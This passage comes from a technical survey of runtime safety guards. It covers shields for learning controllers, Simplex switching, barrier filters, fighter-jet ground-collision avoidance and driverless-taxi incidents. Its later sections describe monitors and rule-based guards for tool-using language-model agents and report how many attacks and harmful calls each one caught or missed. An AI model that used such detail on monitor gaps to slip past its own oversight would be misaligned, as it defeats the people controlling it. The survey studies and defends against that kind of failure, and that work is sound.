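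### Lost reward and dependence on the shield

A shield blocks no more actions than its model requires, but a pessimistic model can make it block many. If the designers assume a doorway beside every wall, the cart will brake early on every trip. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a shield can restrict exploration and lead to worse policies. They add that taking small risks early in training might reduce the total risk, because the system would learn about its surroundings sooner. That argument is reasonable in a simulator, where a crash harms no one, but in a warehouse the early risks fall on the people working there.

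In the early experiments, shielded learners performed no worse than unshielded ones, and in most tasks they improved faster. Those tasks had accurate models, so the results provide little evidence of how much a poor model would reduce performance. Designers can measure that reduction by training with and without the shield in a simulator and comparing the rewards.

A learner can also come to depend on its shield. Suppose that whenever the cart's learner proposed to accelerate near the wall, the shield made the cart hold its speed instead, and the learner received the reward for holding speed. The learner may then propose to accelerate every time it approaches the wall, and the cart will drive safely as long as the shield works. The designers' fault tree might list "learner proposes a bad action" and "shield fails" as two faults that must coincide to cause a crash. But this learner routinely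 proposes the bad action, so a shield failure alone is enough to cause one.

Punishing rejected proposals reduces the learner's dependence on the shield, though on the larger grid it also led to a worse route. A preemptive shield avoids false credit because the learner never proposes a blocked action. But the learner then has no experience of those actions, so it won't have learned to avoid them if the shield fails.

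## Guards for vehicles, aircraft and robots

A shield for a cart on a short track can be a small table, but a car or an aircraft moves continuously and has too many possible states to list. Engineers often protect these machines with the Simplex architecture, which pairs the main controller with a fallback controller. The main controller does the normal work and doesn't need to be verified, so it can be a neural network or a human pilot. The fallback does much less, perhaps only braking in a straight line, and in the original design engineers prove beforehand that it keeps the machine safe. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches control to the fallback when the main controller gets too close to a violation.

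In 2026, Zheng and colleagues still chose this design as the basis for guarding machines with learned components. In their plan, the monitor gets its thresholds from testing and the rules it checks from verification. Hobbs and colleagues advise against such a guard if a simple controller could do the whole job, because the guard adds cost and parts that can fail.

### Where the switch has to act

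The switch has to act while the fallback can still recover. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at v = 2 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by a = 1 metre per second every second. The brakes take hold t = 0.2 seconds after the robot crosses the switching point (all these numbers are illustrative). During the delay the robot keeps its speed, so the distance it needs is:

v × t + v² / (2a) = 2 × 0.2 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4 metres

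With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the robot covers 1.0 metre before it starts to brake, and the switching point moves out to 3.0 metres. Other changes matter even more:

| Situation | Covered during the delay | Covered while braking | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.40 m | 2.00 m | 2.40 m |
| Delay of 0.5 s | 1.00 m | 2.00 m | 3.00 m |
| Main controller accelerates at 1 m/s² during the 0.2 s | 0.42 m | 2.42 m | 2.84 m |
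| Brakes half as strong | 0.40 m | 4.00 m | 4.40 m |
| Twice the speed | 0.80 m | 8.00 m | 8.80 m |

The third row is easy to forget. An unverified controller may take the worst possible action just before the guard takes over, so the calculation should assume that it accelerates unless something prevents it.

The formula must use the longest possible delay, which is hard to establish if the guard itself runs complicated software. De Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, describe a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. A solver checked each movement command, but the team could never find a guaranteed upper limit on the solver's running time. They therefore added a second guard that makes the drone hover if the check has not finished just before the deadline. In their experiments, this guard kept the drone inside the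 fence when the check ran late. Designers also have to decide what to do with a command that arrives after the deadline, because the software calculated it from an old position.

### Giving control back

The fallback cannot do the machine's normal work, so the main controller usually has to get control back. The simplest rule returns control as soon as the switching condition no longer holds. Suppose the robot's brakes engage at once instead of after 0.2 seconds. A tenth of a second later, the robot is moving at 1.9 metres per second with 2.205 metres left, and the switching condition requires only 2.185 metres. The main controller regains control, accelerates and triggers the switch again. Hobbs and colleagues note that such rapid switching can wear out parts and make the ride unpleasant.

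A latched switch keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as the vehicle stopping, a fixed time passing or a person giving approval. This leaves the main controller in control less of the time, but it prevents rapid switching between the two. Requiring a person's approval makes most sense when the main controller has a fault that will probably recur, since returning control automatically would probably cause the same emergency again.

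### Checking the fallback's plan while the machine runs

For many machines, even the fallback is too hard to prove safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for that proof by checking each of the fallback's plans at runtime.

At each step, the main controller outputs one command. The fallback builds a plan that begins with that command and ends in a condition the machine can maintain indefinitely, such as standing still. A decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command from the last stored plan.

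The small cart is again at speed 2 with four free cells, and its stored plan is "brake, brake". If a new plan starts by accelerating, the cart would need six cells to stop, as in the shield example, so the module rejects the new plan and follows the stored one. Holding speed 2 for one step before braking needs only three cells, so the module accepts "hold, brake, brake".

A badly programmed fallback might produce the plan "hold, hold, brake, brake", which needs five cells. The module would reject the plan and brake, even though holding the speed for one step would have been safe. A bad fallback therefore makes the cart slower but not less safe.

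Mehmood and colleagues prove both halves of this. If the machine starts with a safe plan and the module accepts only safe plans, the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers do. The proof is by induction, because the module only replaces one safe plan with another. But a module that rejected every plan would also satisfy this theorem. They also prove that the main controller always keeps control if its commands never rule out a safe plan, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

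In a test of the design, simulated F-16 aircraft flew across a circle. With neural networks alone in control, two aircraft collided. With the guard, all 15 crossed and stayed 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembled a roundabout. The method still needs an accurate model of the aircraft and a computer fast enough to check plans in flight. It requires the difficult proof for the module instead of the fallback, which is worthwhile when checking a plan is much easier than finding one.

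### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex either leaves a command alone or replaces it completely. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a number h, calculated from the machine's state, that is positive while the machine has room to spare and zero at the edge of the doomed states. If delay is ignored, a suitable function for the robot is:

h = d − v² / (2a)

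Here d is the distance to the wall, so h is the distance that would remain if the robot braked fully now. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The spare distance may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as less of it remains. The designers choose α, which sets how quickly the distance may shrink.

To turn this into a limit on the command, let u be the robot's acceleration, with negative values for braking. The distance d shrinks at rate v, and v changes at rate u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the requirement and solving for u gives:

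u ≤ a × (αh/v − 1)

With d = 3 metres, v = 2, a = 1 and α = 1 per second, h is 1 and the limit is −0.5, so the filter requires braking of at least 0.5 metres per second squared. The table gives the limit at other distances for the same speed, and the result if the main controller commands full acceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

| Distance to wall | h | Highest permitted u | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
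| 6 m | 4 m | 1.0 m/s² | command passes unchanged |
| 4 m | 2 m | 0 | robot holds its speed |
| 3 m | 1 m | −0.5 m/s² | robot brakes at half strength |
| 2 m | 0 | −1.0 m/s² | robot brakes fully |

The filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the main controller issued. If the main controller is already braking at 0.7 metres per second squared at a distance of 3 metres, the filter changes nothing.

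A Simplex switch that ignored delay would do nothing until the robot was 2 metres from the wall, and would then brake fully. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently. A larger α makes it behave more like the switch. With α = 2, for example, the filter still lets the robot hold its speed at 3 metres. Hobbs and colleagues tested both kinds of guard on a simulated car that accelerated towards a wall as hard as it could. Both prevented the collision, and the barrier filters were slightly more conservative because of the α term.

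The designers have to choose h, the measure of distance from danger, so that some available command always satisfies the requirement. With h = d − v²/(2a), full braking always does, as long as h is not negative. With h = d, the requirement becomes v ≤ αd, which doesn't contain the command. A robot 1 metre from the wall at 2 metres per second breaks this rule, and no command can fix that at once, because braking changes the speed only gradually.

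A push from behind could still make h negative, and the filter would then require more braking than the robot can produce. A barrier filter therefore still needs a fallback, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for cases in which no command satisfies the requirement. Delay can also cause a collision. If the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late, a robot that commands full braking 2 metres from the wall has only 1.6 metres left when they take hold. It hits the wall at about 0.9 metres per second, even though h was not negative at the time of the command. A simple correction is to subtract the distance covered during the delay from h, which then reaches zero at 2.4 metres.

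The Robotarium, a laboratory where people control small robots over the internet, uses barrier filters to protect its equipment. Users submit their own programs, and checking each one in advance would take the staff too long. The filters treat every program as a black box and change the program's commands only as much as needed to prevent collisions.

### Filters built from reachable sets

Engineers can easily find a formula for h when there is one robot and one wall. For a drone flying among buildings in the wind, they may have to compute the safe states numerically, either before or during the flight.

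A program can approximate the largest possible safe set in advance, using a backward search like the one for the cart but with continuous motion and the worst possible wind at every moment. The filter then intervenes only when it has to. State explosion is again the difficulty, since six variables with 100 values each give a trillion combinations. A hand-made barrier function avoids this calculation but may rule out many safe states.

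During the flight, a filter can instead compute all the states that the machine could reach if the fallback took over now. The filter lets the main controller continue if none of these states is prohibited and the machine would always end up in a small region that engineers have already shown to be safe. Suppose the robot brakes at between 0.8 and 1.0 metres per second squared, depending on the floor. After the 0.2-second delay, it stops between 2.4 and 2.9 metres further on. The filter has to use 2.9 metres, because a calculation based on average braking would underestimate the stopping distance on floors where the robot brakes less well.

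This approach adapts better to a changed load or a new obstacle, because the filter only has to update its simulation. It also doesn't require engineers to compute a large safe set in advance. But as the filter simulates further ahead, the range of possible futures widens and small errors in the model grow. Hobbs and colleagues describe a compromise in which engineers compute as large a safe set as they can in advance, so that the fallback reaches it sooner and the simulation can be shorter.

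A Simplex switch can use reachable sets to determine when to hand over control, and a gradual filter can use them in place of a formula for h. A drone in gusty wind probably needs them, but a single robot in an empty aisle hardly does.

### NASA's verified framework for drones

Switching rules look simple, but it is easy to make a mistake in the timing. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, present a general proof of the Simplex architecture that a computer has checked step by step. Engineers at NASA and elsewhere can reuse it for a particular drone by proving three smaller statements, which apply to the robot as follows:

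- At the start, the robot has not hit the wall, and either the monitor's condition holds (more than 2.4 metres left) or braking can still stop the robot in time.
- If the monitor checks at least every 0.2 seconds, the main controller cannot hit the wall between two checks. Whenever the monitor's condition fails, braking can still stop the robot.
- From any state in which braking can still stop the robot, the fallback never hits the wall.

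The second statement relies on the 0.4 metres. If a check finds more than 2.4 metres left, the robot has more than 2.0 metres left at the next check, which is enough for its brakes. The proof doesn't depend on how the main controller works, but it does assume that the robot cannot exceed 2 metres per second. If the fallback is allowed to return control, engineers have to prove a fourth statement, that the monitor's condition holds again when it does so.

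In the framework's first example, one drone follows another and slows down if it gets too close. The formal proof showed that the safety argument works only if the monitor checks often enough, and this requirement becomes part of the sensor specification. But the switching formula printed in the paper appears to be wrong. With a stationary leader, no extra spacing and the robot's numbers, it gives 1.98 metres, which is less than the robot needs even with no delay. The proof files, which NASA has published, may not contain the mistake, but the proof would not cover a drone that used the printed formula.

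In the second example, another aircraft approaches head-on, and the fallback moves the drone sideways without slowing it down. The two must stay a distance D apart, each flies at up to V, the drone accelerates sideways at A, and the monitor checks every τ seconds. The fallback must take over while the aircraft are still more than this distance apart:

D + 2V × (τ + √(2D/A))

The square root is the time the drone needs to move D to the side. With illustrative values of 10 metres, 10 metres per second, 5 metres per second squared and 0.2 seconds, this time is 2 seconds and the switching distance is 54 metres. The main controller resumes control once the other aircraft is more than D behind. Another rule in the framework proves that the drone can return to normal operation in at least one possible run, but not that it always will.

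### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best-known guard of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), overrides human pilots to keep F-16s from hitting the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and holds this manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear.

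Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average speed of its fall, the aircraft would have hit the ground little more than three seconds later.

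The developers required the system first to do no harm, then not to interfere, and only then to prevent collisions. It must not act during mid-air refuelling, during a landing, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly to pull up, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

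The developers therefore had to know how late an alert pilot would pull up. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers decided from the results that a manoeuvre would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the student's dive, 1.5 seconds corresponded to more than 1,300 feet of height, so even a late intervention needs a lot of height.

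*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The totals probably differ because the organisations published them at different times, since an earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system.

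Counting a "save" also means judging what would have happened without the system. The student in Arizona was regaining consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder himself. NOWnews (2026), in *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*, reports that a Taiwanese pilot passed out in December 2025 in an F-16 that did not have the system, and the aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. He woke after repeated calls from another pilot and landed safely. Some of the pilots on the official list might also have recovered without the system, but with a few seconds left it seems unlikely that many would have.

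AFRL says that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The count of saves cannot confirm this, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

After Taiwan lost an F-16 and its pilot off its east coast in January 2026, lawmakers pressed the air force to install the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) sooner. The air force plans to equip the whole fleet before the end of 2028 (*F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July*, Taipei Times, 2026). But it said that a computer failure could have caused the crash. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails. If he is right and the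 mission computer was at fault, Auto GCAS would not have saved the pilot, because the same fault would have caused the crash and disabled the guard (a common-cause failure).

### When stopping is the wrong fallback

Auto GCAS needs only one manoeuvre because pulling up is nearly always the right response to approaching the ground. When there are several dangers, the fallbacks can interfere with each other: an aircraft that dives to avoid another aircraft may hit the ground. One solution that Hobbs and colleagues describe combines the ground and aircraft guards in a single system that rejects any manoeuvre leading into the ground, but this is expensive to develop. Another keeps the guards separate and deals with the most critical danger first. This is easier to verify, but the aircraft may enter a no-fly zone while avoiding the ground.

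A fallback also has to end in a state that the machine can stay in. A car can stop and a drone can hover, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving but can circle. These states are safe only under certain conditions. A hovering drone eventually runs out of power, and the warehouse robot should not stop in an escape route during a fire alarm.

Masson's example of a pinned person shows that stopping can also prolong an injury. The warehouse robot could instead slowly reverse its last movement, or release its arm joint so that someone can push the arm away. But releasing the joint would be dangerous if the arm were holding a heavy box above somebody's head. The designers therefore need separate responses for before and after contact, and a force sensor or similar device to detect the contact.

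A driverless Cruise taxi made the opposite mistake in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. California's Department of Motor Vehicles described the accident when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the taxi, which braked hard but struck her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour before it stopped again.

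Cruise explained the second movement in the recall report it filed with the US road-safety regulator that November. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull out of traffic. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and the new software keeps them stationary after such a collision. Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

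Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor collisions, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. This vehicle should have stayed where it was, and it was able to, but it pulled over because it had misclassified the collision. A rule like the robot's restart rule might prevent this. After a collision, the vehicle could treat the space underneath it as occupied and stay still until a sensor or a person has confirmed that nobody is there. Vehicles would then block the road after some harmless bumps, but that is much less harmful than dragging someone.

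Blocking the road is more serious when many vehicles do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, another driverless-taxi company, said afterwards that its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requested confirmation at the same time that the answers came late, and the waiting vehicles added to the congestion. Waiting for a person is a cautious fallback for a single car, but the power cut acted like a common-cause failure across the fleet because it made many vehicles need help at once and overloaded the workers who provide it. Waymo responded by giving its vehicles information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer requests.

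A stationary vehicle can also be a danger near an emergency. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, emergency services can tell an operator to keep its driverless vehicles out of an area, such as the streets around a fire, and to move out any already there. A vehicle whose only response to something unusual is to stop could not comply.

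## Guards for AI agents that use software tools

An agent built on a language model acts by calling tools. The model writes a request, such as "send this email to Bob", and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. A guard can check each request before the software acts on it, much as a shield checks the cart's moves. The state of a software agent is much harder to write down than the cart's distance and speed, because it includes files, mailboxes, user accounts and anything the agent has passed on to other agents.

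Harm also often comes from a sequence of calls that would each be harmless alone. In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and uploads the report again. The first and third commands are identical, but a guard should allow the first and block the third, so it must keep a record of what the second command did to the file.

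### A calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a small agent that resolves calendar clashes. Its three tools list events, update an event and send an email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the email to colleagues reveals the reason, even though nobody attacked the agent and every tool worked.

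To anticipate such cases, Doshi and colleagues adapt the first steps of STPA. They list the people affected, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss, and the other attendees value timely news, so a late notice is also a loss. These losses lead to two requirements. A notification may contain only the essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user authorises it. The agent must promptly tell all other attendees about every change.

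A program can't check a phrase such as "private information", so the next step is to turn each requirement into an exact rule:

- **Information flow:** An event's details are private to everyone who does not attend it. Anything derived from private data is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient.
- **Ordering:** Each update of an event must be followed directly by one email to every attendee.

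The first rule treats the appointment's details as private to Bob, the user, whatever they are, because he is the only person attending. It does not depend on recognising that a disease is a sensitive subject, which a language model checking the email might fail to do.

The agent reads both events into the same text before it writes the email, so anything it writes afterwards could derive from either event. A strict guard therefore has to treat every email as private. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that does this by blocking all emails after the agent has listed the events. The two rules then conflict, because an agent that has listed the events and moved the meeting must write to Bob but is not allowed to. Unless the user can release the email, the agent is in a doomed state, and the guard should have stopped it from moving the meeting. A more flexible policy hides unrelated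 events from the model before it writes, which lets the agent satisfy both rules.

The guard applies the rules through four tiers:

| Tier | What the guard does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses the call | Private data would go into an email |
| Require | Insists on a further call | One email to each attendee after a change |
| Allow | Lets the call through without asking | The first notification to each attendee after a change |
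| Confirm | Asks the user | An email might need to include private information |

"Require" is the hardest tier to enforce, because a guard that can only block calls cannot make the agent email Bob. The guard would have to send the email itself, or hold back the change until the emails are ready.

The rules also depend on someone labeling the tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that currently includes only optional hints about what a tool does. Doshi and colleagues propose making three labels compulsory: what the tool can do, how confidential its data are, and whether its output can be trusted. A label could also be "unsure", in which case the system would ask the user. A company can probably rely on the labels of its own tools, but a tool from an open market could be mislabeled, and the guard would then apply its rules using wrong information.

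Doshi and colleagues checked the design with a bounded search in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Without the rules, the search quickly found traces in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none, and the agent could still move a meeting and tell the participants. They conclude that violations "cannot occur with the given tools", a stronger claim than a bounded search can support.

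The calendar agent has been proposed and formally modeled but not deployed. The program that would intercept real tool calls is still at the planning stage. Nobody has yet measured how often the labels would be wrong or how often the guard would interrupt the user.

### When blocking a call prevents the harm

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, sets out four conditions under which blocking calls is enough to enforce a "never" rule:

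1. Every effect passes a checkpoint that can hold it back.
2. Checks and effects happen one at a time, so the guard judges each call against what has actually happened.
3. The guard rejects every call that would break the rule.
4. If the guard rejects a call or fails to answer, the call does not go out.

Induction shows that the completed effects always form a permitted sequence. Let L be the set of permitted sequences, u the sequence of effects completed so far, and x the next effect. At the start u is empty, and the empty sequence is in L. The guard releases x only if the longer sequence ux is in L, and a blocked call leaves u unchanged, so u stays in L after every call.

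A guard that enforces a shared spending limit has to complete one purchase before it checks the next, or reserve the money as soon as it approves a request. Suppose a team of agents may spend 100 dollars in total, and two of them each request 60 dollars at the same moment. If the guard checks both requests before it records any spending, it approves both and the team spends 120 dollars.

The third condition also requires the guard, like any monitor, to observe everything the rule depends on. The drawback of the fourth is that if the guard crashes, the agent's work stops too.

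The first condition depends on how completely the developers have installed the guard. Ferrando's guard can hold back only the calls they have routed through it, so any other call goes out unchecked, however good the rules are. If the agent hands a task to an agent run by someone else, the guard may receive reports of the work but cannot control it.

A guard that keeps a separate history for each agent may miss a harmful sequence of actions if several agents work together and each carries out one step.

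### Attempts and effects

A guard has to record blocked actions separately from completed ones. Suppose the calendar guard blocks an email to Bob because it contains private data. If the guard records the email as sent, the ordering rule will count Bob as notified, and he will never hear that the meeting has moved. If the guard records nothing, nobody reviewing the agent's work will see that it tried to send private data.

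Ferrando describes another mistake, involving a monitor for the rule "never request an action without approval". A single unapproved request breaks this rule permanently, even if the guard blocks it. The monitor then stays in violation and rejects every later request, including approved ones. This may be right if one attempt should end the task, but otherwise it makes the agent useless. Resetting the monitor after each rejection doesn't always solve this, because a reset could erase the record of an approval or its withdrawal. The guard should decide whether to allow each new call based on completed effects and other relevant events, such as approvals, and keep a record of attempts for review.

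Ferrando tested this design on a program that responds to computer faults by collecting diagnostic data, saving a checkpoint, making a repair and sending a report. One monitor checked the order of events. Its rules required an approval within the six steps before a repair and a saved checkpoint within the three steps before it, and prohibited sending any report marked as secret. A second monitor read the address and text of each report. Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences with 34 tool calls, six of which broke a rule.

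| Monitors in use | Forbidden calls carried out (of 6) | Permitted calls blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Order of events only | 2 | 0 |
| Report contents only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Used alone, the first monitor missed a report sent to an unapproved address and a secret report with the wrong label. The second monitor, used alone, missed one repair with no approval and another whose approval was too old. With both in use, the guard could block a forbidden call and still let a legitimate report go out afterward.

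In a second test, approvals and reports passed through different software, and each report needed an approval for the same incident. The guard correctly allowed or blocked all eight reports when it monitored both approvals and reports. When Ferrando hid the incident's identity from the guard, it allowed a report about one incident on the basis of an approval for another. When the guard monitored only the reporting software, it blocked both legitimate reports because it had no record of their approvals.

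Ferrando chose the rules and wrote the sequences, so the tests show that the mechanism works but not how often it would prevent harm in practice. The first monitor added only about 0.3 milliseconds to a tool call, but the monitors in the timing test did no real checking.

### Rules written by people and by models

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules that each have a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can make the guard ask the user before the agent transfers money to anyone who is not a verified family member. The guard can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or tell the model to reconsider. Telling the model to reconsider is the weakest response because it returns the decision to the model that proposed the action.

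The paper tests the language on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds. According to its table, the agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79 per cent. The paper claims over 90 per cent, which matches the table if one leaves out two kinds of risk for which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw in question. People then reviewed the flagged programs and allowed 58 to run because they judged them harmless. The results varied by kind of risk, and for one kind the rules flagged only three of 25 programs.

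In simulated household tasks, the rules prevented every hazardous action in the test, and the share of safe tasks completed fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Checking a condition took less than three milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical run of the coding agent. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the rules would probably work less well against new kinds of risk.

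OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the cases. Its rules flagged 87 per cent of the risky code. For household tasks, the rules blocked only 71 per cent of the dangerous actions, though 96 per cent of the actions they blocked were dangerous. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. Users soon notice when a rule is too broad because it stops useful work, but they may not notice that a rule is too narrow until a dangerous action gets past it.

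*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) extracts rules from companies' written policies and from laws. A language model turns each policy into a logical formula, splits vague rules into more concrete ones and merges duplicates. When the agent proposes an action, the guard looks up the relevant rules, and another language model uses tools to check which of their conditions hold.

The guard does not treat these rules as absolute. Each rule has a weight, and the guard allows an action if acting scores well enough compared with not acting. Suppose a rule against leaking private data has weight 1 and a rule to notify attendees has weight 2 (illustrative weights). An email that leaks the reason for the change breaks the first rule and follows the second. Its probability in the model is

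e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73,

compared with 0.27 for not sending it, so the guard may let the email through. Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules are wrong, and enforcing them all absolutely would block too much harmless work. But a weighted rule no longer guarantees that the action it forbids never happens.

Chen and colleagues report that their guard found 90.1 per cent of rule violations and raised false alarms in 4.8 per cent of cases. It also made 64.7 per cent fewer queries to commercial models and took 58.2 per cent less time than earlier guards. The team built the main benchmark themselves, using two known kinds of attack, so the figures may not hold for other kinds.

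### Predicting a violation

The guards described so far check the agent's next call. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tries to intervene earlier by estimating what is likely to happen later. It describes each situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and counts how often one situation follows another in recorded runs. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of that step is about 17 per cent. The guard uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold.

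They tested it on household tasks with an agent based on a small language model:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it replan | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

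The strictest setting prevents nearly all unsafe runs, but the agent then completes only about one task in ten. Warning the agent instead lets it complete far more tasks, but about one run in seven is still unsafe. Stopping the agent is also a doubtful response in some of these tasks because it can leave a hazard in place, such as a stove that was still on when the agent left the kitchen.

The estimates come from 30 recorded runs per task. A set of driving tests also used 30 runs per scenario, but the theory cited in *ProbGuard* requires between 185 and 1,016 to guarantee accurate estimates in those tests. The guard assumes that the next step depends only on the listed facts. If an agent behaves differently after reading a hostile web page, and none of the facts records this, the estimate will be wrong however many runs the designers collect. Speed is not the main obstacle, since looking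 up a stored probability takes less than 50 milliseconds.

### Watching the operating system

A guard on tool calls checks only the request. If the request is "run this script", the script may read files, contact websites and start other programs without making separate tool calls. The operating system has to handle each of these actions, so a guard placed there can catch actions that a check on tool calls would miss.

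In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) first studied what developers want such a guard to enforce. They found 1,361 rules in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. Of these, 29 per cent concern a single event, such as "never push to main directly". Another 16 per cent depend on earlier events, such as "run the full test suite before committing". The rest concern the contents of files (38 per cent) or the agent's reasoning and style (17 per cent), which the operating system cannot judge. Most of the rules that software could check leave some detail unspecified, such as which command runs the tests.

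ActPlane therefore lets the agent fill in these details and has the operating system enforce the resulting rules. The agent can add rules for itself, but it can't weaken rules loaded before it started. When ActPlane blocks an action, it also gives the agent the reason, because a bare error message often doesn't show what to do differently. In a test with 114 violations, ActPlane detected 88, and the agent then complied in 86 of those cases. Without the explanations, it detected 86, but the agent complied in only 27.

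Zheng and colleagues also ran 361 office and personal-assistant tasks designed to lead to harm. Without a guard, 106 ended in unsafe behaviour, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these. It also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks that had been safe without it. A language model wrote the rules for each task from its description, which often pointed to the danger because these tasks require an unsafe act. The description would help less if an agent received a harmful instruction halfway through a harmless task. ActPlane slowed replayed agent work by 1.9 per cent and a much more demanding test by up to 8.4 per cent.

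The Linux operating system lets a guard block some events before they happen, but reports others only afterwards. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) presents a rule language for servers in general, not specifically for AI agents. Its compiler rejects any rule meant to block an event that Linux reports only afterwards, so users don't end up relying on a rule that can't be enforced.

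Guards in the operating system also lack context about what an action means. They can detect that a program opened a connection and wrote data, but not that it sent an email or that the user had asked for the email. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for securing agents, therefore recommends them only as a backup to guards that have this context.

### Trying each command on a copy

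Tether, a system built by Sistla and colleagues, runs each command on a disposable copy of the files. It records what the command does and holds back any message to the network. If the rules permit everything the command did, Tether applies the changes and sends the messages. Otherwise, it discards them.

Each file has a label, which passes to any copy. In the status report example, copying the inventory over the report makes the report confidential, so Tether blocks the second upload. This also works if the agent passes the inventory through several other files first. Tether cannot follow every calculation inside a program, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing the first. This avoids missed leaks but causes some false alarms.

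The rules can contain mistakes, and the experiments use 24 of them, with many exceptions. Sistla and colleagues therefore used a proof checker to prove seven properties of the whole set, for example that secret data never reaches an outside host. The proofs cover traces of any length, unlike the Alloy check of the calendar agent. But they concern simplified actions such as "copy" and "upload", and they do not apply if Tether translates a real command into the wrong action. The group also tested this translation with many randomly generated commands for that reason.

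An evaluation compared Tether with a language-model judge on recorded runs of coding agents. The judge was Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that reviews each command before it runs. It was tested with its default instructions and with Tether's rules added.

| Benchmark | Guard | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 |
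| MonitoringBenchHonest | Judge, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Judge with Tether's rules | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 |
| LinuxArena | Judge, default | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 |
| LinuxArena | Judge with Tether's rules | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 |

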